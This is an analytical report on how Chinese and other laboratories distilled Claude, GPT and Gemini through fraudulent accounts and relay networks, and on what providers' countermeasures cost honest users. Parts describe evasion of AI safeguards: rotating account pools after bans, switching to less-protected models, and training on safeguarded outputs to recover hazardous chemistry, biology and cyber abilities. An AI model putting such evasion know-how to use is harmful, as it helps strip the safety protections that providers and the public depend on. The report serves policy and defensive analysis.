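Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours. A model trained on an older model's answers doesn't improve when a newer version comes out, so a laboratory that wants to keep up needs continued access. A ban can't take back the answers already collected, but it can still hurt a distiller that doesn't quickly find other accounts.

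The laboratories got the accounts through relay networks. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

### Why limits on single accounts miss a campaign

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over a month that would be about 22 exchanges a day, which an ordinary programmer could easily make. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account wouldn't affect the average account. A limit of 335 would make the laboratories use twice as many accounts. At $5 each, the price in the earlier invented example, another 24,000 accounts would cost $120,000, a small expense for a company that trains large AI models.

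The number of exchanges per account varied widely, though. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even with almost 1,000 accounts, it would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges per account, so a limit might have slowed it down.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a July 2026 attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. On July 24 and 25, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. That averages about four requests per user, too few for any reasonable limit to catch. OpenAI then found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users and says it had fully disrupted the cluster by July 28.

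A provider can find such a campaign by comparing accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal a common purpose. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns.

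As an invented example, suppose one in 1,000 ordinary accounts sends a prompt with a certain unusual structure on any given day. Among 24,000 unconnected accounts, the provider would expect about 24 to do so. If 2,000 do, chance is a very poor explanation, even if each account sent the prompt only once. But a popular app or tutorial could also lead thousands of honest customers to send nearly the same prompt, so the provider needs other evidence, such as a shared payment card, before banning the accounts.

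### The larger campaigns of mid-2026

In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and published totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the table also gives a daily average.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
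| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total is more than nine times the February figure for all three laboratories. But not every exchange produces a new training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its model-development systems. Moonshot saved at least some of the Claude answers it had passed on to its own customers and used them for training.

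At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Accounts that busy should be easier to notice than those in the February campaigns. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. DeepSeek and Xiaomi had sent requests through some of the same accounts.

Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. This is harder to address with bans, because a laboratory that buys such data needs no account for Anthropic to close. MiniMax had set up its own relay through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect the conversations. In May, Zilan Qian had called the systematic sale of relay logs unverified. The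 SenseTime case is more direct evidence that the trade exists, though Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records.

Chinese laboratories aren't the only ones trying this. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026 that companies and researchers around the world had tried to extract Gemini's abilities. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google didn't name the people responsible, but says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's full reasoning.

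### Accusations from Washington

In a memo dated April 23, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, took up the companies' complaint and accused foreign entities based mainly in China of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Kratsios accepted that the resulting models lack the full abilities of the American ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. But he warned that they could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reported. The day before the memo, a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions on those responsible, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

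In September the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

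Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and R1 had already come out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download without an account.

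The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and withdrew it from June 12 to July 1. By the end of July, Moonshot was already denying that K3 came from distillation. Moonshot would therefore have had only a few weeks to collect the data. That may have been enough time to improve K3 late in its training, but not to shape its whole development.

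Chinese military researchers have used distillation to build a model they could use with classified information. In the summer of 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, drawing on research by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* summarises the findings. One paper came from the People's Liberation Army's Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyberwarfare. Its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries, according to Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*. They designed the new model to run inside military networks, where OpenAI can't monitor its use or cut it off.

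In another project, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data. MyJoyOnline reports that the resulting model classified text for social media monitoring. Both models used to produce training data were weak by 2026 standards. A research paper also doesn't prove that the armed forces rely on the system it describes. The Chinese military, China's foreign ministry and OpenAI didn't respond to Reuters.

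### The replies, and the case for doubt

Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot told Chinese media Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation. That doesn't rebut the separate charge that Moonshot used fraudulent accounts to get Claude's answers, because a company could have collected millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to something else.

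When Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba first became public in June, the company didn't respond to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In the newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, called distillation a widely used way to compress models and accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. SenseTime was one of the companies Anthropic accused three months later. An analysis from Fudan University similarly presents the American campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's open models.

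The Straits Times reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment.

Critics also accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that many people have accused them of training their own models on other people's work without permission. That is a fair objection to calling distillation theft, but it doesn't show whether the campaigns took place.

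A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check who was behind the accounts. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for linking part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. OpenAI wasn't sure that a single actor was responsible for the whole campaign. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI also didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how many attempts succeeded.

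Anthropic has given more detail, saying it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. But Anthropic holds most of the records, competes with the companies it accuses, and cites distillation as a reason for the export controls it supports. Its figures are good evidence that someone sent a huge number of coordinated requests, but readers have to rely more on Anthropic's word about which company sent them and what it did with the answers.

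### How much of a rival's progress does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The NSA, CISA and FBI base their stronger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the effort the companies put into getting answers doesn't show how much those answers improved their models. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't estimate how much worse those models would have been without them.

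Anthropic has also tried distillation itself, and found that it significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had collected. So the laboratories could have gained a lot, depending on how good their models already were and what other training data they had.

A delay at Z.ai is evidence from outside the American companies. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but fell behind. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If losing access to American models' answers delayed GLM-5.5, Z.ai must have been relying on them. But this account comes from one anonymous source, and Z.ai released another model that same month, GLM-5.4, which the company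 says can match models about three or four times its size because of a new design.

Blocking distillation probably affects some stages of training more than others. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and takes enormous computing power, while post-training improves how it performs particular tasks. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Voice of America that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, and therefore the smaller updates that companies release between flagship models. Limits on computing power have a greater effect on pretraining. A Chinese laboratory could therefore use Claude to make its model much better at programming and still need thousands of advanced chips to build the next one.

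The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by the companies they copy.

### Do dangerous abilities carry over?

Style is probably the easiest to copy, because every answer shows the teacher model's tone and layout. A student model may learn to sound like an expert without learning enough to answer correctly. Coding is harder to copy, but the student's developer can request the programs it needs and run them to see which ones work. Dangerous skills are even harder to collect directly, because the provider's filters block many of the useful questions and some answers are difficult to check without a laboratory.

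Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5's cybersecurity skills but, according to Anthropic, gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled so much of the attempt. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models' safeguards were weaker. Safeguards can protect a dangerous skill from direct copying, but a distiller can look for the same skill in a less protected model.

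Training on harmless-looking answers can also improve a model's dangerous abilities. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training open models on such answers from protected frontier models closed about 40% of the gap to an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks. For example, if the open model originally scored 20 and the frontier model 70, the open model would score about 40 after training. The effect was larger with stronger frontier models and more training data.

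Anthropic reports a similar result from its own research, in which a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. One likely reason is that better general reasoning lets a model make more use of what it already knows. Anthropic gave no figures, and some of Kaunismaa's co-authors work there, so confirmation from an unconnected group would be valuable. Neither source compares how well dangerous abilities and coding skill transfer to the same student model.

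The teacher's safeguards are much less likely to carry over. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's filters, and someone collecting examples of good work will probably throw out the teacher's refusals. Kratsios accused distillers of deliberately stripping out safety measures, but they could lose most of them just by keeping only the useful answers. A developer who wanted the student to refuse dangerous requests would have to train it to do so.

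A student model can pick up some traits its developer never intended to copy. VentureBeat's *Subliminal learning* describes Anthropic research in which students acquired a teacher's hidden characteristics, including harmful ones, through distillation. But the effect depended on both models starting from the same or a very similar base model, so a Chinese company's own model probably wouldn't acquire Claude's tendency to refuse this way.

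In April 2026, researchers from several institutions, including Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. They found that it was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in areas with both peaceful and harmful uses, but refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. Anthropic warns about this combination. The comparison can't show how much of K2.5's ability came from Claude rather than from Moonshot's own work. Either way, a user Anthropic has banned can download K2.5 without opening another account.

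## Which countermeasures work, and what do they cost legitimate users?

AI companies can make accounts harder to get and keep, which slows down both banned users and distillers, who train rival models on the answers they collect. Most of the available measures also place some burden on honest customers, and no company can recall a rival's model once it has been trained.

### Protecting keys

Automatic scanning is a simple defence against the theft of keys that programmers leave in public code. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, searches public projects for Anthropic's keys and sends any it finds to Anthropic, which revokes them and tells the owners (GitHub, 2024). GitHub also scans for other companies' keys, and it announced another partner in July 2026 (*Improvements to secret scanning and public monitoring*).

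The main advantage of having the provider revoke leaked keys is that nobody has to wait for the owner to act. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials of all kinds that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). It says companies often leave a leaked key in place because they fear that replacing it will break software their customers use. If the provider revokes the key first, the owner may get that outage without warning.

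GitGuardian also counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that such a count depends on which secrets the scanner recognises and how it handles duplicates. Finding a key doesn't show that it still worked or that anyone abused it. GitHub's Push Protection, which blocks uploads containing secrets it recognises, is more likely to miss keys from newer AI companies.

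Scanning source code misses keys that appear only in a finished website. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined about 10 million websites as a browser would load them and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, including 181 for OpenAI. The credentials had been exposed for an average of 12 months. The researchers emailed the affected organisations, and about half of the credentials were gone within two weeks. The study had no comparison group, but the credentials had been exposed for so long that the emails probably caused most of the removals. Even after a key is deleted from a web page, anyone who has copied it can use it until somebody revokes it.

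More than four fifths of the 1,037 strings in the study that looked like OpenAI keys did not work. The researchers think most of these were real keys that their owners or OpenAI had already revoked or replaced, but the study can't show whether a thief obtained them first.

Thieves also take keys from places that public scanners can't search. In late March 2026, criminals compromised LiteLLM, a popular program for connecting software to several AI companies' models. Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that this could expose many AI keys. Credentials that expire after an hour would help, because a thief who wants to resell access for a month would have to keep stealing new ones. An hour can still be long enough to do harm, since the intruder CrowdStrike studied sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

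Owners can also restrict what each key can do. In early 2026, researchers showed that people could use exposed Google keys to reach Gemini and run up bills of thousands of dollars a day. Google began blocking leaked keys from Gemini and promised narrower default permissions for new ones, but United Nations University reports that Google hadn't finished fixing the underlying problem by February 19. Many older keys that organisations had put on public websites were still at risk.

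A spending cap limits the damage when other countermeasures fail. If a firm cap had been available, the Mexican developers whose $180 monthly bill became $82,000 could have set one at $500 and still had plenty of room for normal use. But a cap also shuts off the owner's software once a thief has used up the allowance, and it hardly affects a banned user who wants only a few dozen answers.

### Making accounts harder to farm

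Companies often require new customers to supply something that costs money, such as a phone number or a payment card. If one phone number can verify several accounts, this requirement raises an account farmer's costs less than a provider might expect. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the provider's error can be. If a number costs *K* and can verify *m* accounts, and each account has other costs of *c*, a farmer who uses every number fully pays *K*/*m* + *c* per account. A provider that assumes one number per account will expect the farmer to pay *K* + *c*.

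Suppose a phone number costs $4 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs another $1 to create. The table compares two ways to make creating accounts in bulk more expensive.

| Rule | Honest user with one account | Farmer, per account |
|---|---|---|
| Five accounts per number | $5 | $1.80 |
| Five accounts per number, and the number's price doubles | $9 | $2.60 |
| One account per number | $5 | $5 |

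Doubling the price costs the honest user $4 more and the farmer only 80 cents more per account. Limiting each phone number to one account nearly triples the farmer's cost and adds nothing to the honest user's. These prices are invented. Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues found that the usual assumption overstated the cost of farmed accounts by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

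The model doesn't cover account farmers who reuse a phone number after a ban. A provider could refuse any number linked to a banned account, but phone companies reassign old numbers, so a stranger might inherit the ban. A strict limit on accounts per number also causes trouble for families who share a phone.

Providers can also offer less free credit. At its prices, Poison Claude can make up to $15 from an account with $100 of credit. With $10 of credit, it would make at most $1.50, so an account that cost it $5 would lose money. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* summarises Lenhard's argument that resellers depend on getting tokens for almost nothing, so any added cost encourages them to look for an easier target. Some resellers also use accounts that are billed later and never pay, which providers can prevent by taking payment in advance. Reducing free credit hurts students and small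 startups, who may have no other way to try an expensive model.

IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* quotes some developers on an online forum who argue that heavily subsidised plans encourage resale. Tighter usage limits on flat-rate subscriptions would make it less profitable to split a plan among strangers, but would also affect honest subscribers who use the model all day.

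All these measures work by reducing the reseller's discount. If Poison Claude had to charge the official price, most of its customers would have little reason to use it, but a banned fraudster who makes money with Claude might still pay it.

To keep a banned person out, a provider has to recognise them when they return. It can look for shared cards, devices and network addresses, but this can produce false matches because everyone in a university or block of flats may share one network address. If a provider has 100 million honest users and its system wrongly links one in 10,000 of them to a banned person, automatic bans would shut out 10,000 innocent people. Human reviewers could catch many of these mistakes, but the credit on an account created in bulk may be used up by the time they decide.

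### What photo-ID checks add

OpenAI introduced identity checks in April 2025 for organisations that wanted to use its more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current rules, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, require an original government ID and sometimes a selfie, and businesses may have to supply registration or tax records. A customer who isn't approved can keep using whatever was already available, so a banned user can avoid the check by using only the models and features that don't require it.

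Anthropic began asking some Claude users for photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identity this thoroughly. Anthropic may require the check when someone tries to use certain capabilities or when its routine checks raise a concern. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users need the physical document in hand, and organisations must also give a business registration number. An account that passes the check can still be banned later.

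OpenAI lets a person verify only one account or organisation. This could be a much stronger barrier than a phone number, since an account farmer can buy another number more easily than recruit another person. If the provider keeps a record of the identity after a ban, the farmer needs a new person for every replacement account.

Farmers can recruit new people. Qian reports that agents travel to poorer countries to do this, and she compares it with the black market for Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to prove they are human. Sellers there offered scans from Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. If a verified Claude account cost $30 more than an unverified one, the 33 accounts per success in the earlier invented example would cost another $990. Farmers can also try AI-generated documents and deepfakes, though Qian gives no figure for how often these pass Anthropic's checks.

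Selective identity checks also miss some users. In the acknowledgements to her article, Qian says she was still using Claude in mainland China through a VPN without having to verify her identity. Checking every user would close that gap, but it would mean collecting identity documents from millions of people who have done nothing suspicious.

### Finding and closing relays

A relay can pass every sign-up check and still serve thousands of strangers, so the provider has to detect it from its traffic, for example when one subscription is active at all hours or many accounts connect from the same server. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told WIRED that the company uses a range of detection systems and has disrupted proxy networks serving China (*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*). The article gives no figures for how many networks Anthropic disrupted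 or for how long. Chinese users often complain that Anthropic has suspended them without warning.

A relay with many suppliers can survive the loss of one. Zhang and colleagues found that one service in their audit combined more than 54 upstream providers, some of undisclosed origin. Several AI and cloud companies would have had to act at about the same time to shut it down, but each could see only its own part of the traffic.

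Sharing information between companies would help, but information about keys is easier to share than information about people. When GitHub sends Anthropic an exposed key, Anthropic can check that it is real and revoke it without learning anything about the thief. A warning about a person might contain private information or be wrong, and if every provider acted on a mistaken warning, an innocent user could lose access to all the leading models at once. Companies can reduce that risk by exchanging technical details, such as a relay's server addresses, and letting each recipient check them against its own records.

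Cloud companies need to take part too, since a developer's ban doesn't apply to accounts on Amazon's or Microsoft's service. Google already requires customers of Fable 5 to let it share their traffic with Anthropic. Anthropic can then look for the same pattern on two services, though customers with confidential data may not welcome another company reading it.

Lawsuits let a provider act against things it doesn't control. Through its case against Storm-2139, Microsoft had a website seized and identified several people, but it sued five months after noticing the first stolen key, and the public record shows no judgment. That is far too slow to stop a relay that can reopen within hours, so a lawsuit makes more sense against an operator with a business or property to lose.

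### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's regional restrictions originally did not stop a Chinese company from buying access through a subsidiary in another country. In September 2025, Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. It argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help the military or to train competing models.

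The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the ban could affect. The ban could also affect hundreds of millions of dollars of Anthropic's own revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025).

The ownership rule gives Anthropic a clear reason to refuse a contract or close an account once it knows who owns the customer, but it is much less useful against a company that hides its identity. Anthropic says Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, well after the rule and the first photo-ID checks were introduced. Alibaba might have had more without these controls, but they didn't stop large-scale access.

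### Reserving the most dangerous abilities for vetted users

Some companies keep a model's most dangerous abilities away from ordinary accounts. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for their successors, released on November 9. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

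*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends a similar system. It compares vetting users to banks' anti-money-laundering checks, and suggests penalties for customers who let unauthorised people use their accounts.

Opening accounts in bulk is hard in a small programme because each applicant has to look like a real organisation with a plausible need. Staff can phone a hospital or look up a security company's past work, which would be impossible for millions of free accounts. A successful applicant also has more to lose by reselling access, since a ban could end a project that no other model can support. The provider can also learn each customer's normal pattern of use.

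None of this stops someone from stealing a login from an approved organisation. In mid-2026, Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, the programme that gave selected partners access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. If each of 150 organisations had a 1% chance of losing a working key in a given year (an invented figure), and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one losing a key would be about 78%. The tip METR received about hackers targeting it suggests that criminals already consider such organisations worth targeting.

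Such a key also comes with weaker filters, but the provider can reduce the danger by accepting it only from the customer's own network and calling the customer if the key's usage changes. These measures are practical for a few hundred organisations but would be a nuisance for a small company whose staff travel. A researcher without a well-known employer may never get through the application.

### Should cloud companies have to identify their customers?

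In January 2021, a US executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying foreign customers of American cloud companies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require the companies to verify these customers' identities, make sure their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

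The proposal would do little about relays, even if it became law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* explains that it covers services on which customers can run software of their choice. That includes renting a server, but probably not sending questions to Claude through Anthropic's API. A Bedrock customer would probably face checks anyway, because Bedrock access comes with a general Amazon cloud account. The proposal also defines a reseller as a foreign person with a formal business relationship with the cloud company, and most relays have no such relationship.

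*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, predicted that the proposal would be ineffective, create new privacy risks and make American cloud companies less competitive. *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that criminals could turn to cloud companies outside US jurisdiction and urged the government to coordinate with its allies.

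The draft also offered companies an exemption from the identity checks if they ran a programme to deter abuse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes the institute's work on a version that several providers could run together. A shared programme seems better suited to countering relays, because the companies could compare abusive traffic without collecting a passport from every customer.

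The rule is still a proposal. Comments closed in April 2024, and *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* (2026), published by VOVE ID, a company that sells identity checks, describes a final rule as yet to come. The government could still finish it, because the president extended the national emergency behind it in March 2026 (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026).

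A separate rule on access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers need a licence if they know a foreign data centre will use the chips to give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask data centres about their customers and may also need to know about those customers' customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

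That could make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to rent the computers it needs to train a model on Claude's answers, but it would have almost no effect on a fraudster who buys a few dollars' worth of Claude through a relay.

The Commerce Department may not have the authority to impose all of the new rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it that authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) traces the doubt to earlier official opinions, including one from 2014 that using software online without downloading it isn't an export. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it hadn't become law by mid-November. It will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it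 before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

### Does every control create a way round it?

Qian argues that controls on access rarely stop determined users. They raise the cost of access, which creates a profitable market for anyone who can lower it. China's internet censorship produced a trade in VPNs. Similarly, when AI companies blocked countries and began checking phone numbers, cards and faces, sellers appeared who could supply or fake them.

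The relay trade supports much of this argument. Anthropic has some of the strictest controls of any AI company, but Claude is still widely available in China at a fraction of its official price. Much of the industry also existed long before new controls made Claude accounts another product it could sell. Maleki and colleagues cite older studies of markets for fake Twitter accounts and for people paid to solve CAPTCHAs.

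But the existence of a market doesn't show that the controls are ineffective. People pay to get around an obstacle because it hinders them, as Qian herself acknowledges. Jet Night's outages and other sellers' promises of free replacement accounts suggest that revocations and bans hurt the trade. The rise in underground account prices is weaker evidence because demand was also growing.

Chinese customers pay less for resold access than Americans pay for official access, despite having to get past four kinds of checks that Americans don't face, because the relay gets its tokens cheaply through free credit, shared subscriptions or theft. While these sources remain open, controls on who may open an account do little to raise the price. Smaller credits and faster key revocation would probably have more effect, but Qian's examples are mostly controls on opening accounts.

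Her argument is also about people who want to use Claude for ordinary work but live in countries where Anthropic restricts access. There are enough of them for their fees to fund account farms, customer support and constant repairs. If Anthropic excluded only people it had caught misusing Claude, far fewer customers would need a relay, and some relays would close. The regional restrictions may therefore help banned criminals regain access by keeping relays in business.

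Anthropic could reply that letting Chinese companies in openly would be worse, because they could use Claude for military work or to train competitors. But open access would also let Anthropic see who its Chinese customers were. Which risk is greater depends largely on how much the restrictions reduce use by Chinese laboratories and the military. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges make it harder to assume that they reduce it much.

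### What honest users pay

Identity checks create a new collection of sensitive data. Anthropic says that its contractor, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies, that Anthropic staff can view them when necessary, such as during an appeal, and that the company doesn't use them to train models. Its age checks are more private. *Age assurance on Claude* states that the company receives only a pass or a fail. That result alone wouldn't help Anthropic recognise a banned person who came back with the same passport, but in principle the contractor could report that a document had already been used without revealing whose it was.

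Qian warns that people who sell images of their faces to account farmers could end up in legal trouble if someone reuses the images to open fraudulent bank accounts. Stricter checks by AI companies increase the demand for these sellers.

Some honest users can't pass the checks at all. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts digital IDs or temporary paper documents, and OpenAI requires an ID from a country on its list. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described using a Taiwanese ID in Chinese with an account in English. The system reported a mismatch and wouldn't allow another attempt with a passport. Another forum user, ryanlldridge, sent a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical document and then found verification no longer available.

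These are individual complaints, and nobody has published a failure rate. But OpenAI says staff can't override the result, so an honest mistake may be permanent. Anthropic allows several attempts and offers a help form afterwards, which is fairer to someone with a blurry photo but also gives a forger more chances.

Wrongful bans are easier to estimate, at least roughly. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, about 0.4% of the 11.4 million accounts it banned. The true share of mistakes is probably higher, because many people don't appeal. If every banned user had appealed and won as often as those who did, Anthropic would have reversed about 1.2 million bans. That is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal than people who run bulk accounts. Even a much lower figure would mean hundreds of thousands of wrongly closed accounts in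 six months.

Theft also leaves some victims with the bill. After the OpenCode breach, OpenAI restored its customers' credits, while the Mexican developers said Google had offered them nothing. Providers could promise to refund any charges above a customer's usual spending when thieves use a stolen key. This would give providers a stronger reason to offer firm spending caps and stop unusual traffic early. It would also encourage fraud, because a customer could sell access to a relay and then report the key as stolen.

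## How much of the gap between revocable access and open weights remains?

A banned user who returns through a stolen key or a relay still sends requests to the provider's computers, while someone who downloads open weights has a copy outside the developer's control. The table compares both with an honest customer's access.

| | Closed model, used lawfully | Closed model, stolen or resold access | Open weights |
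|---|---|---|---|
| How long access lasts | Until the provider closes the account or retires the model | Hours to weeks for each key or account, then a replacement | As long as the user keeps the files |
| Volume | Up to the account's limits | Large bursts, with interruptions | Whatever the user's hardware can handle |
| Price | Official price | Often a small fraction of the official price, and nothing for a thief | Free files, but the user pays for computing |
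| Privacy from the provider | Provider can usually read requests and knows the customer | Provider can usually read requests but doesn't know the user | Complete, if the user controls the machines |
| Removing safeguards by training | Limited to what the provider's fine-tuning service allows | Same limits, and only if the account includes fine-tuning | Unrestricted |
| Patching or withdrawing the model | Provider can do both | Provider can do both | Developer can do neither to existing copies |
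| Traces for investigators | Requests, payments and customer details | Requests under another name, and perhaps a reseller's records | Only what remains on the machines involved |
| Capability | The best public models | The same models, if the seller is honest | Several months behind |

Stolen access can briefly provide more model use than most people could get from their own hardware, as CrowdStrike's intruder showed. But heavy use gets a stolen key noticed, whereas an open model keeps running as long as its user pays for the machines.

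Using an open model can be cheaper than stolen or resold access to a closed one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the cost of simulated cyberattacks in which a model uses 100 million tokens. One run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's open V4-Pro. A relay charging 10% of the official price would cut the cost of the Claude run to about $8.50, which is less than GLM-5.2 but about seven times as much as V4-Pro.

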